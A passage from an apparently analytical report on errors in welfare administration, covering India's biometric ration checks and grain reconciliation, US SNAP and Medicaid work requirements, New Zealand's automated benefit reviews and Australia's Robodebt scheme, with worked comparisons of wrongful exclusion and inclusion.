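Authentication alone did not reduce leakage or government spending. The average household received about as much grain as before, but its unsuccessful trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 a month. The cost of collecting a ration, including travel and lost time, rose 17%, from 41 rupees to 48.

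Some households lost their entire ration, which the average does not show. The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers calculate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations across the 17 districts their sample represents.

The losses fell on the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, which adds 2.3 points to the rate for all households and accounts for almost all of the overall increase. On average they lost 49 rupees' worth of grain a month, which the paper gives as 10.6% of what they had received in one passage and 12.6% in another. They were poorer and less educated than households with linked cards.

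Most of the exclusion therefore came from unlinked cards, and a more lenient match threshold would have done little to prevent it. Poor connectivity does not seem to have been the main cause either, because the effects were no worse where the phone signal was weak. An override could have helped people with unlinked cards as well as people with worn fingerprints.

#### When the state cut supplies

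The government had always sent each shop enough grain for all its registered customers, regardless of what the dealer had done with the previous month's delivery. In July 2017, it began what officials called reconciliation, using the devices' records to deduct the grain that each dealer should still have had in stock.

Suppose a dealer hands out 85% of his monthly grain supply for eight months. The device records leftover stock equal to 120% of a month's supply, so the government sends him nothing in the first month of reconciliation and 65% of the usual amount in the second. His customers notice no difference if he still has the leftover grain, but some go home without grain if he has already sold it.

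The early areas had 11 months of such records and the late areas two, so the average shop had about 7,700 kg of recorded stock in the early areas and 3,300 kg in the late ones. The results, in rupees per ration card per month, were:

| | Fall in grain sent | Fall in leakage | Loss to beneficiaries | Loss to beneficiaries per rupee of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early areas, first month | 182 | 120 | 62 | 0.52 |
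| Early areas, four-month average | 86 | 44 | 42 | 0.96 |
| Late areas, first month | 92 | 72 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Late areas, four-month average | 46 | 30 | 16 | 0.52 |

Over the four months, beneficiaries lost about one rupee for each rupee of leakage removed in the early areas, and about half a rupee in the late areas. Whether the policy was worthwhile depends on how much a rupee matters to a poor household. In the early areas, the government saved 86 rupees and beneficiaries lost 42. If the dealers' lost illicit profits are ignored, the policy was worthwhile there only if a rupee was worth less than about twice as much to a beneficiary as to the treasury. In the late areas, the break-even point was about three times. Under the earlier welfare weights, a rupee is worth exactly twice as much to a household at half the poverty line with an inequality aversion of 1, and four times as much with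 an inequality aversion of 2.

This calculation is generous to the policy because it treats the loss as shared by all households. In the first month, the share of beneficiaries who received nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas and 4.3 points in the late ones. Across the districts the sample represents, another 1.2 to 1.7 million people got no ration that month, depending on when the districts outside the study received their devices. Adding the 300,000 who had already lost access through authentication gives the 2025 published version's total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost their benefits at some point.

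Dealers and beneficiaries both disliked reconciliation, and the state suspended it after four months. It tried again in August 2018.

### The dispute over the evidence

Only the results for authentication alone come directly from a randomised experiment. Reconciliation began everywhere in the same month, so Muralidharan and colleagues estimated its effect by extending the trend from the first half of 2017 and measuring how far supplies fell below it. As a check, they looked at salt, sugar and kerosene, which the same shops sold but the government did not reconcile, and found no similar drop. The difference between early and late areas, however, relies on randomisation, because it was random which dealers had 11 months of records.

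Drèze, Khera and Somanchi objected in an Ideas for India article that the researchers' public summaries blurred this distinction. The summaries reported that leakage had fallen and left readers to assume that the experiment had shown it. Drèze and Khera had taken part in a survey of 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017, which concluded that authentication had caused "pain without gain". They saw the randomised results as confirming this, and reconciliation as a further disaster.

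Drèze and colleagues also questioned whether the drop in leakage was lasting. Some dealers still had grain from earlier months and handed it out when deliveries stopped. The study counts this as lower leakage because customers received more relative to what the government sent. But a dealer can hand out old stock only once, so Drèze and colleagues call the result a temporary recovery of past leakage.

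In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have separated the two kinds of evidence but stood by the result. Nobody had proposed another reason why supplies of only the reconciled goods would fall suddenly in July. Dealers in the early areas had also expected to lose money, since they predicted before reconciliation began that the bribe needed to get a dealer's licence would fall by 72%. The researchers prefer the first-month figures as a guide to the future because the state enforced its rules more strictly that month. Drèze and colleagues emphasise the four-month figures, which make the policy look worse.

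There is convincing evidence that reconciliation narrowed the gap between grain sent and grain received, but it covers four months of a policy the state was already relaxing. It cannot show how much leakage would fall in an ordinary year.

#### Would a fresh start have worked?

Muralidharan and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the state had ignored old stocks and started every dealer at zero. They used the random difference in recorded stock between early and late areas to estimate how the harm grew with the size of the stock, and extrapolated to zero stock. By their estimate, leakage would have fallen by 77% and beneficiaries would have received slightly more grain than before, though the gain is too small to distinguish from no change.

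Drèze and colleagues consider this very speculative and doubt the statistical method. The researchers answer that the comparison is sound because chance determined which areas had larger stocks. Chance does make the two groups of areas alike at the start, but the estimate also assumes that the extra nine months with the devices affected the results only through recorded stock. That assumption would fail if, for example, dealers in the early areas used the extra time to learn how to get around the system. The estimate is a good reason to try a fresh start, preferably in a few districts first, but a weak basis for promising that nobody will lose food.

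The two groups also disagree about technology. Drèze and colleagues prefer smart cards, which they consider simpler and more reliable than checking fingerprints against a central database. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that reconciliation does not need a live connection, but they attribute the harm mainly to the state's focus on saving money.

Neither technology stops a dealer from giving a correctly identified customer 15 kg of rice and recording 20 kg. Drèze and colleagues describe such cuts as one of the two main forms of leakage in Jharkhand. In the study, households reported receiving less grain than they had signed for with their fingerprints. Under reconciliation, a customer could have a reason to sign for too much, because the shop's next delivery depended on how much grain it had recorded giving out.

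### Cancelled cards and the death of Santoshi Kumari

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar. In March 2017, its chief secretary announced that all unlinked cards would become void on 5 April. According to Drèze and colleagues, the state did not inform the cardholders, and its own figures for the number of cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

The Wire reported that 213 cards in the study's sample disappeared from the list between 2016 and 2018, and that only 26 of them were fake, although the government described the cancelled cards as fake. The other 187 (88%) belonged to real households. Some of these households may not have been eligible, but Drèze and colleagues think they were few because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

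One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district who died on 28 September 2017. Neighbours and activists said that the family could not get rations and that she had asked for rice before she died. The government blamed malaria. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The Wire describes her death as the first in a series of alleged starvation deaths in the state.

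The cancellation is therefore established, but the cause of death is still disputed. Both explanations could be true, since a badly nourished child is less able to survive an infection. The family had lost its card altogether, so it would be wrong to cite her death as a case of a scanner misreading a fingerprint.

Muralidharan and colleagues found no significant effect of authentication on average food security, but the policy could still have contributed to deaths, because a survey of a few thousand households would probably miss a harm that affected one family in 100,000. An agency should account for the possibility of such a death by assigning greater harm to a wrongful exclusion.

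### Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards

The state of Andhra Pradesh had better results with biometrics. It introduced Smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment programme. In an earlier randomised study, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that the cards reduced leakage and made it easier for recipients to collect their money. Of those surveyed, 93% viewed the cards favourably, compared with only 44% for the new system in Jharkhand.

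Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years and allowed staff to pay people manually if they had no card or their fingerprint check failed. Two years after the launch, fewer than half of payments used biometric authentication, while Jharkhand passed 90% within six months. Andhra Pradesh also paid agents to bring the money to villages, so the new system was more convenient even for people who had no trouble with the old one.

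Leakage fell in Andhra Pradesh even though most payments still bypassed the check. One reason may be that much of the money there had been going to nonexistent beneficiaries or to households that had done no work, whereas nonexistent beneficiaries were rare in Jharkhand. The savings went to legitimate recipients, so the state's spending did not fall.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of overrides, because nobody randomised them and the two programmes also differed in what they paid, how fast they grew and what each government wanted. Still, Andhra Pradesh reduced leakage while allowing plenty of manual payments, which is evidence against the claim that overrides always defeat the purpose of biometrics.

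### India's rules in 2026

India's Supreme Court ruled in September 2018 that governments could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, the ruling also explicitly required governments to provide overrides so that nobody would lose benefits over a failed check. But a person whose check fails at a shop still depends on the dealer knowing the rule and being able to act on it.

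The central government says that 99.7% of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and 99.8% of ration shops have electronic devices, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. The high linking rate suggests that missing links should cause far less exclusion than they did in Jharkhand. But a government can also raise the rate by cancelling unlinked cards, which removes the people who held them from the count.

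The government has continued to extend biometric checks. From 1 October 2026, it required them for refills of subsidised cooking gas (Burt, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, 2026). It also planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give holders three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*, 2026). Inactivity is poor evidence that a family does not need food. When the Jharkhand researchers asked households why they never collected their rations, only 1% said they had not tried because they didn't need them.

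#### Faces and other documents

The Aadhaar authority announced on 29 September 2026 that ration shops can offer face authentication to people with unreadable fingerprints. It left each state to decide whether to adopt the option, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible* (2026). Jammu and Kashmir's government had to tell worried cardholders that the face check was not compulsory, Kashmir Life reported in *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies*.

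Face authentication excludes some people too. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court heard that many blind and partially sighted people could not complete it without help, Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*. Amar Jain, the lawyer who brought the application, said that having to rely on others deprived them of privacy and independence. The court, which had already ordered improvements, warned the government and the Aadhaar authority that they would face contempt proceedings unless they gave a detailed response and a fixed timetable for an accessible version.

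An October 2026 notification from the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment gives stronger protection, but to a small group. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* ("Scheme benefits will be available even without Aadhaar", 2026) presented a notification of 14 October as relief for the general public. It seems to be the same notification that The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) and Organiser's *PM CARES Scheme* (2026) describe as applying to a single scholarship scheme for schoolchildren.

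Under this rule, no child may lose the scholarship because of failed authentication or the lack of an Aadhaar number. If a check fails, staff should try another biometric or a one-time password where feasible. A child without a number can show proof of having applied for one, along with a birth certificate, passport or school certificate. Older students can use a voter card, driving licence or ration card.

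Delhi made a similar change in November 2026 for its new citizen data platform. It accepts other identity documents and requires its IT department to tell people about them, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026). Telling people is important because those who don't know of an alternative will probably give up.

### Choosing the default

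When a check fails, an agency can refuse the person, let them retry, use another method, or pay now and check later. The invented ration programme can show how these options compare. At the medium threshold, 198 genuine people and 99 impostors fail each month, and one impostor gets through. Suppose a retry with another finger lets through half the genuine people and 1% of the impostors who failed, and another method, such as a text message or a document, lets through 90% of the genuine people and 10% of the impostors.

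| What staff do after a failed check | Wrongful exclusions | Wrongful inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 198 | 1 |
| Retry once, then refuse | 99 | 2 |
| Use another method, then refuse | 20 | 11 |
| Pay now and check later | 0 | 100 |

Refusing at once is hard to defend here, because allowing a single retry prevents 99 wrongful exclusions and adds only one wrongful inclusion. Offering another method prevents 79 more exclusions and adds nine wrongful inclusions. Paying everyone prevents the last 20 exclusions but adds 89 wrongful inclusions, so in a single month it is worthwhile only if the error ratio, k, is at least 4.5.

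Over a year, the comparison depends on whether the same people keep failing. Suppose they do, the same impostors come each month, and a follow-up visit settles each case correctly before the next collection. Paying first then leads to about 110 wrongful inclusions and no wrongful exclusions. Trying another method and refusing anyone who still fails leads to about 130 wrongful inclusions and 240 wrongful exclusions, so paying first produces fewer errors of both kinds. If 99 new impostors instead arrive every month because they have heard that the shop pays everyone, the required k goes back up to 4.5.

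These figures exclude the cost of visiting 297 people in the first month. Staff could cut the number of visits to about 110 by first trying another way to check identity and provisionally paying only those who still fail, though impostors with good false documents would then escape a visit. Provisional payment suits a small monthly food ration because each mistake costs the government little and a refusal may leave someone hungry. For a large one-off payment, a delay of a day or two while staff verify the person's identity may do less harm than paying provisionally.

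#### Making an override work

A fallback helps only if the people who fail the main check can use it. A widow with worn fingerprints may have no other family member to scan a finger for her and no phone to receive a text message. An agency should therefore measure how many people fail both the main check and the fallback. People who lack other documents need a further option, such as a neighbour or local official who can vouch for them.

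People whose biometrics fail regularly should not have to prove it every month. After two or three failures, staff could verify the person once and record a standing exemption. Jharkhand's system let customers collect the previous month's ration along with the current one, but older entitlements lapsed. Someone who failed the check three months in a row therefore lost food permanently, even if the scanner worked in the fourth. An agency can prevent this by keeping the entitlement open until it has resolved the failure.

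The dealer must also be able to use the override without losing money. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow named Olasi whose fingerprints do not work. Before reconciliation, a dealer might give her rice anyway, because the government would replace it. After reconciliation, he would have to cover the loss himself unless the device credited him for a manual sale. If the rules allow an override but the stock records do not count the sale, he has a good reason to send her away.

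The main objection to overrides is that dishonest dealers can use them to record sales that never took place. The risk is real, but abolishing overrides would not make the records reliable, since fingerprint records in Jharkhand also overstated what customers received. An agency can look for shops with unusually many manual sales and visit some of their customers. It can also telephone a random sample of cardholders, including those with no recorded sale, to ask what they received. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend regular calls like these to find out quickly whether a reform is hurting people.

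A fixed limit on overrides, such as 2% of each shop's sales, would be a mistake. A shop that serves many elderly labourers may need 10%, and its dealer would have to refuse genuine customers after reaching the limit. A high number of overrides should lead to an inspection of the shop, while its customers continue to receive their rations.

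## Deciding what happens when paperwork is missing or late

People who pass every identity check can still lose a benefit because a form did not arrive. Most programmes periodically ask recipients to confirm their circumstances, and many close the case if they get no answer within a set period, such as 30 days. This is a procedural denial, because the agency has not found the person ineligible. The rule contains no score or probability, but it still sets an error ratio by treating silence as enough evidence of ineligibility to stop a payment.

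### How much silence proves

Suppose an agency reviews 10,000 recipients, of whom 9,500 are still eligible. The deadline passes without a reply from 800 of the eligible people and 200 of the 500 ineligible ones. Silence is real evidence here, since ineligible people are nearly five times as likely to miss the deadline. It raises the chance that someone is ineligible from 5% to 20%. But 80% of the people who missed the deadline are still eligible, and the agency has to choose a rule for all 1,000 of them:

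| Rule after a missed deadline | Wrongful exclusions | Wrongful inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Close the case | 800 | 0 |
| Continue paying and check | 0 | 200 |

Closing does less harm only if k is below 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25. The agency would have to believe that one wrongful inclusion is more than four times as bad as one wrongful exclusion. The earlier formula for inferring k from a cut-off gives the same limit if we replace the cut-off with q, the share of non-responders who are still eligible.

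Counting how long each error lasts widens the gap. If a wrongly closed case takes four months on average to reopen and a check takes two months, closing causes 3,200 months of wrongful exclusion and checking causes 400 months of wrongful inclusion. Closing is then justified only if k is below 0.125. Even if the agency is so short of staff that each check takes a year, that threshold rises only to 0.75.

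Few agencies know their own q. They could estimate it by picking a few hundred silent cases at random and investigating them before closing any. q will differ between benefits, because a permanent disability rarely ends within a year, while unemployment often does.

### The theory that hassle selects the needy

Economists have a serious argument for making benefits a nuisance to claim. Suppose a form and an interview take four hours and the benefit is worth $60. Someone who can earn $20 an hour would lose $80 in wages by claiming it, so they won't apply, while someone who can earn $8 an hour would lose only $32, so they will. The agency has screened out the better-off person without measuring anyone's income. Nichols and Zeckhauser set out this idea in 1982, and economists call such a hurdle an ordeal.

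A condition on what recipients may do can have the same effect. Slack and Ulph (2014), in *Optimal Universal and Categorical Benefits with Classification Errors and Imperfect Enforcement*, model a benefit for people who cannot work, which recipients lose if they take a job. People who could earn a lot do not apply, because they would have to give up their wages. With full enforcement, wrongful rejections always reduce welfare, but wrongful awards increase it under some conditions. Slack and Ulph take this as support for Goodin's advice to lean towards generosity. But their model assumes that applying is no burden, so it does not justify long forms.

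The weak point in the case for hassle is its assumption that a form takes everyone the same number of hours. A person with no car, irregular shifts or severe depression may need ten hours. At $8 an hour, that time is worth $80, so this person drops out along with the one who earns $20 an hour.

Studies of real programmes have had mixed results. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) cites four papers in which hurdles removed people at least as needy as the average recipient, and five, including a field experiment in Indonesia, in which hurdles improved the selection. Hassle sometimes works as the theory predicts, so an agency that relies on it needs evidence from its own programme.

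### Work requirements for food assistance

Cai and colleagues studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit. Adults who are fit for work and have no dependent children can receive SNAP for only three months in any three years unless they work, volunteer or train for 80 hours a month. The government suspended this rule during the Great Recession, and states brought it back at different times in different counties.

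The researchers linked SNAP records to employment records for 347,000 childless people aged 45 to 55 in Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey. All had received SNAP in the 18 months before the rule returned in 2016. At the time, the rule applied only to people under 50, so the researchers could use a comparison known as triple differences. Suppose participation in the counties that restored the rule falls by 10 points among people aged 45 to 49 and by 4 points among those aged 50 to 55. The 6-point gap might be due to the rule or to something else that affects the younger group. If the same gap is 2 points in counties without the rule, the rule's effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points.

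#### Who left

The real estimate was 4.4 percentage points, or 7% of participants. Employment did not rise; the best estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, and the margin of error excludes an increase of more than 0.2 points. Earnings did not change detectably.

The people who left were poorer than those who stayed. Participation fell by 6.5 points among people who had received the maximum benefit, which goes to those with the lowest incomes, and by 2.2 points among everyone else. The rule did not disproportionately remove people without jobs, who were its stated target.

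The 7% may understate the effect. The records rarely showed who was exempt because of a disability, so the researchers had to treat every childless person under 50 as subject to the rule. A simpler comparison across nine states gave a drop of 13%, and an earlier study of Virginia found 37%. Cai and colleagues suspect that high minimum wages reduced the rule's effect in their five states, partly because people who earn enough each week are exempt.

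Under the law, not everyone who left was wrongly excluded. Someone who worked 40 hours a month was correctly excluded under the rule, but someone who worked 90 hours and could not prove it was wrongly excluded. The data do not distinguish between these cases. They do show that the rule failed to meet the policy's aims, since it neither raised employment nor directed the money to those who needed it most.

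#### When some people cannot comply

Under a standard economic model, the rule could still look worthwhile if it saves enough money, even though it drives out the poor. In that model, people leave because the extra hassle has made the benefit barely worth having, so they lose almost nothing by going. The burden falls only on those who stay and fill in the forms.

Cai and colleagues change one assumption. For some people the requirement is impossible, because they cannot find enough hours, get a place on a work scheme or obtain an exemption. These people lose nearly the whole value of the benefit. The study's inputs lead to these monthly amounts, averaged over everyone in the sample:

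| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benefits the government no longer pays | $7.16 |
| Hassle for people who stay | $9.07 |
| Loss to people who leave, after subtracting the effort they save | $6.62 |

The rule costs participants $1.27 for each dollar the government saves, counting only the people who stay. Including the people who leave raises this to $2.19. If a dollar to someone on the maximum benefit counts twice as much as a dollar to anyone else, the two figures become $1.85 and $3.58.

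The hassle figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes two hours of extra effort a month at the minimum wage of $7.25, but the researchers found no study that had measured the actual time. If the effort takes one hour, the standard model gives a cost of $0.63 per dollar saved, which would justify the rule, while the model that includes people who leave gives $1.56, which would not. The calculation also assumes that nobody who left could have complied. If half of them could have, the main estimate falls from $2.19 to about $1.73, still well above the dollar saved.

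In July 2025, Congress raised the age limit for the SNAP rule to 64 and restricted the exemptions for areas with few jobs. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to reduce SNAP enrollment by 2.4 million people in an average month over the next decade.

### Medicaid

Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal court stopped the scheme in 2019. Sommers and colleagues evaluated the first year and found that coverage fell and employment did not rise. Their survey suggested that over 95% of the people subject to the rule either already met it or should have been exempt, so for most of them, keeping their insurance depended on reporting their work or health.

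Ordinary renewals can have the same effect on a much larger scale. States had to keep people on Medicaid during the pandemic and began reviewing everyone again in 2023. By September 2024 more than 25 million people had lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons, according to the health research organisation KFF. Many of these people had probably found other insurance or earned too much to qualify, so the 69% is not an exclusion error rate. To estimate that rate, a state would have to trace a sample of the closed cases and find out how many people were still eligible.

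The 2025 law also extends work requirements to Medicaid. Most states that have expanded the programme to more low-income adults have until 1 January 2027 to impose an 80-hour monthly requirement, though the federal government can grant delays. Where possible, states must use data they can already get, such as payroll records, before asking people for documents. They have experience of this, since about 60% of the people who kept Medicaid in the post-pandemic reviews were renewed automatically from existing data, though the share varied widely between states. But payroll records will not show that someone cleans houses for cash or is too ill to work, so people in situations like these will still have to provide the most proof.

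### New Zealand's yearly reviews

New Zealand made its reviews compulsory in 2026, which led to thousands of wrongful suspensions. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) requires the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to review certain benefits at least every 52 weeks. The ministry must give people at least 20 working days' notice. If they don't provide the information by the deadline, the ministry must suspend their payments, and if they still haven't responded after another eight weeks, it must usually cancel them. Parliament passed the law in just over five weeks, and it took effect on 2 March 2026.

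The explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* describes a plan to automate decisions in some parts of the reviews to reduce the load on frontline staff. MSD's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) describes the same design for a second group of benefits. Software would start the review, renew benefits for people who confirm that nothing has changed, and suspend and cancel the payments of people who do not respond. Staff would handle the reviews of people who report a change. A staff shortage would therefore delay renewals for people who report a change, but not suspensions.

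#### What went wrong

The ministry expected a third of the people who replied to report a change. About 80% did, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), so staff had 2.4 times as many complicated forms as planned. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that only about 46% of replies came in online. A fault also stopped the emails that tell people they have a new letter. Forms piled up, and the ministry suspended payments to people whose answers it had received but not yet processed.

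Tom Evison, 84, received a letter on 25 July warning that his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances by 28 July. He had already been to his local office, according to The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’*. Through two separate errors, he lost his disability allowance and his Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes.

The second error came from the law. It protects most state pensions from suspension, but its drafters did not extend that protection to the Winter Energy Payment. Pensioners who missed a review for another allowance therefore lost their heating money too.

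| Payment | People wrongly suspended | Arrears (NZ dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefits, because of the backlog | 2,460 | $390 on average |
| Supplementary payments, because of the backlog | 11,990 | $140 on average |
| Winter Energy Payment, because of the gap in the law | 16,270 | up to $301 for one person |

People who had returned their forms were wrongly excluded by any standard, because the law requires suspension only for those who fail to respond. Stopping the winter payments followed the wording of the law but went against its purpose. Staff and clients questioned those suspensions from 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, and for three months they were told that the system was working as the law required. Senior leaders learned the full extent on 13 August, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written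 summary of the review.

#### An error nobody was counting

In June 2025, before the law took effect, the ministry told a member of the public that it had no system for tracking whether people had returned their forms (MSD, 2025). It also had no central data on people it had suspended by mistake, and no official advice for staff on preventing such suspensions. When the reviews went wrong a year later, it had to open 51,000 files one at a time to find out how many people were affected.

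Without a count, ministers could not reliably say whether processing delays had stopped anyone's payments. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, told Parliament in August that he was confident nobody had lost payments for this reason. 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026) reports that the social development minister, Louise Upston, first answered "no" to a similar question and then "possibly". Luxon's assurance and Upston's "no" were both wrong.

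The ministry's planning also made suspensions look like a success. Its impact statement forecast savings from the reviews and other automated processes, and counted the expected increase in suspensions and cancellations towards those savings. But an agency still owes the money it withholds from people who are eligible, so only money withheld from people who are no longer eligible is a saving. If an agency counts both, its reported savings will grow as its paperwork gets harder to complete.

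MSD has apologised and paid the arrears, about $2.5 million for the two groups caught in the backlog. The law does not allow the ministry to pay compensation, so people who borrowed to cover the gap must pay the interest themselves. The review recommends protecting the Winter Energy Payment in law and having someone independent challenge the ministry's workload forecasts.

#### Reversing a generous default

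In May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed a law under urgency that lets the ministry automate almost any benefit decision, with safeguards (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026). The ministry said this would not involve generative AI. The government plans to use automation for parts of medical reviews and for children who turn 18.

A carer's benefit can include a child over 18 who is still in education and not financially independent. Under the older practice, if the carer did not answer the ministry's letter, the payment for the child continued until 31 December. The ministry proposed that software should instead remove the child at 18 unless the carer replies. It argued that fewer carers would be overpaid, which is probably true. But a child who turns 18 in March may have most of a school year left, and a carer who missed the letter would lose the money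 for all of that time. The right default depends on q, the share of carers who don't reply whose child is still at school.

### Comparing the remedies

An agency can renew people from data it already holds, give them more time, or keep paying each person until it finds them ineligible. We can compare these options using the 1,000 people who missed the deadline. Suppose existing data confirm 500 of the 800 eligible people and, by mistake, 20 of the 200 ineligible ones, who are then paid for another year. Suppose also that half the eligible people would reply if they had another month with pay. As before, a wrongly closed case stays closed for four months and an eligibility check takes two.

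| Rule | Months of wrongful exclusion | Months of wrongful inclusion | Checks by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at the deadline | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for one more month, then close | 1,600 | 200 | 0 |
| Renew from existing data, close the rest | 1,200 | 240 | 0 |
| Continue paying and check everyone | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Renew from existing data, continue paying and check the rest | 0 | 600 | 480 |

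Leaving aside the cost of staff time, anyone who thinks a month of wrongful exclusion is at least as bad as a month of wrongful inclusion should prefer either policy in the last two rows to any in the first three. The policy in the final row leads to 200 more months of wrongful payments than checking everyone, but it requires 520 fewer checks, which may make it affordable.

Renewal from existing data also means that people don't have to do anything. New Zealand already uses automation this way to grant the Winter Energy Payment. More than 900,000 people were receiving it in 2022, and MSD estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. Similarly, under the review law, an application for another payment can count as a review if it covers the same facts. Data can be old or mismatched, so an agency should use a match to renew someone and treat a failed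 match only as a reason to ask the person for information.

Extra time helps people who are late but does little for those who never saw the letter. New Zealand allows up to 20 more working days, but only for people who get in touch before the deadline with a good reason. The eight weeks between suspension and cancellation are also a kind of grace period, but benefits aren't paid during them, so a family can be short of food the whole time.

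Continuing payment changes who bears the cost of the agency's delays. If New Zealand had kept paying until staff had read each form, the same backlog would have let some overpayments run longer, but nobody who answered on time would have lost money. At the least, an agency should never suspend someone whose reply is waiting to be processed. To do this, it needs a record of the replies that have arrived, and MSD said in 2025 that it did not have one.

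The main objection is that people will stop replying if they lose nothing by it. In the example, 300 of the 500 ineligible people replied. If those 300 also stopped replying, continuing to pay during a two-month check would cause 1,000 months of wrongful inclusion instead of 400. Even then, closing at the deadline would be the better rule only for someone with a k below about 0.3.

An agency also cannot keep paying someone forever if it never reaches them, because they may have died or moved abroad. Silence becomes stronger evidence that someone is ineligible with each failed attempt by a different route, such as a call, a text message or a visit. Suppose each attempt reaches 70% of the remaining eligible people and 20% of the remaining ineligible ones. After two attempts, 72 eligible and 128 ineligible people have still not responded, and an agency with a k of 4 should keep trying. After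 three, about 22 and 102 are left, and it should close their cases. People who are hard to reach once tend to be hard to reach again, so the agency may need more than three attempts.

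## Deciding when suspicion may stop or reclaim a payment

Many agencies search their records for signs of fraud, such as wages that don't match a claim, and act on what they find. Most claimants are honest, so even a good detector can flag more honest people than fraudsters.

If 2% of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, a detector that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people will flag 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claimants. Only 27% of the 6,700 flags will be right.

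That share depends on how common fraud is among the people checked (the base rate). If 20% were committing fraud, 82% of the same detector's flags would be right. If only 2% were, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of honest people for 80% of its flags to be right.

The harm depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose each claimant receives $100 a month and an investigation takes two months:

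| What a flag triggers | The 4,900 honest people | The 1,800 fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation while payments continue | Answer some questions | Receive another $360,000 |
| Suspension until the investigation ends | Go without $980,000 | Receive nothing more |
| Automatic demand for $2,000 each | Face false debts of $9.8 million | Face debts of $3.6 million |

Suspending everyone withholds $980,000 from honest people to keep $360,000 from fraudsters, so it is worthwhile only if k is below about 0.37. A false debt is also a wrongful exclusion, because it takes back money the family was entitled to. It can do more damage than a suspension because it may cover several years of payments that the family has already spent.

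### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to pursue supposed overpayments of welfare, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The law based each payment on what a person had earned that fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. If the recipient did not supply other details, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights, according to the Royal Commission's overview in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

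Averaging income over a year can produce a debt that a person doesn't owe. Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$750 in every fortnight, so she seems to have been entitled to only A$200. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$3,900, to which the system could add a 10% penalty, even though she reported her income correctly.

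The government had compared the same records for years, but only to decide whom to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and asked employers for details when they needed them. Robodebt extended the search to 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money overpaid in those years. The government was therefore pursuing weaker cases while requiring less proof.

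Recipients had to disprove the debts, some five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

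The department's partner ministry had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Some of those affected went without food or died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

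On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in robodebt compensation, on top of refunds and about A$112 million paid in 2022. About 125,000 people had registered for a share. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

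SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the original budget package was supposed to save. This comparison greatly overstates the scheme's cost. The total is close to the sum of the illegitimate debts and the settlements, so most of it is probably money the government was never owed.

### Michigan's MiDAS

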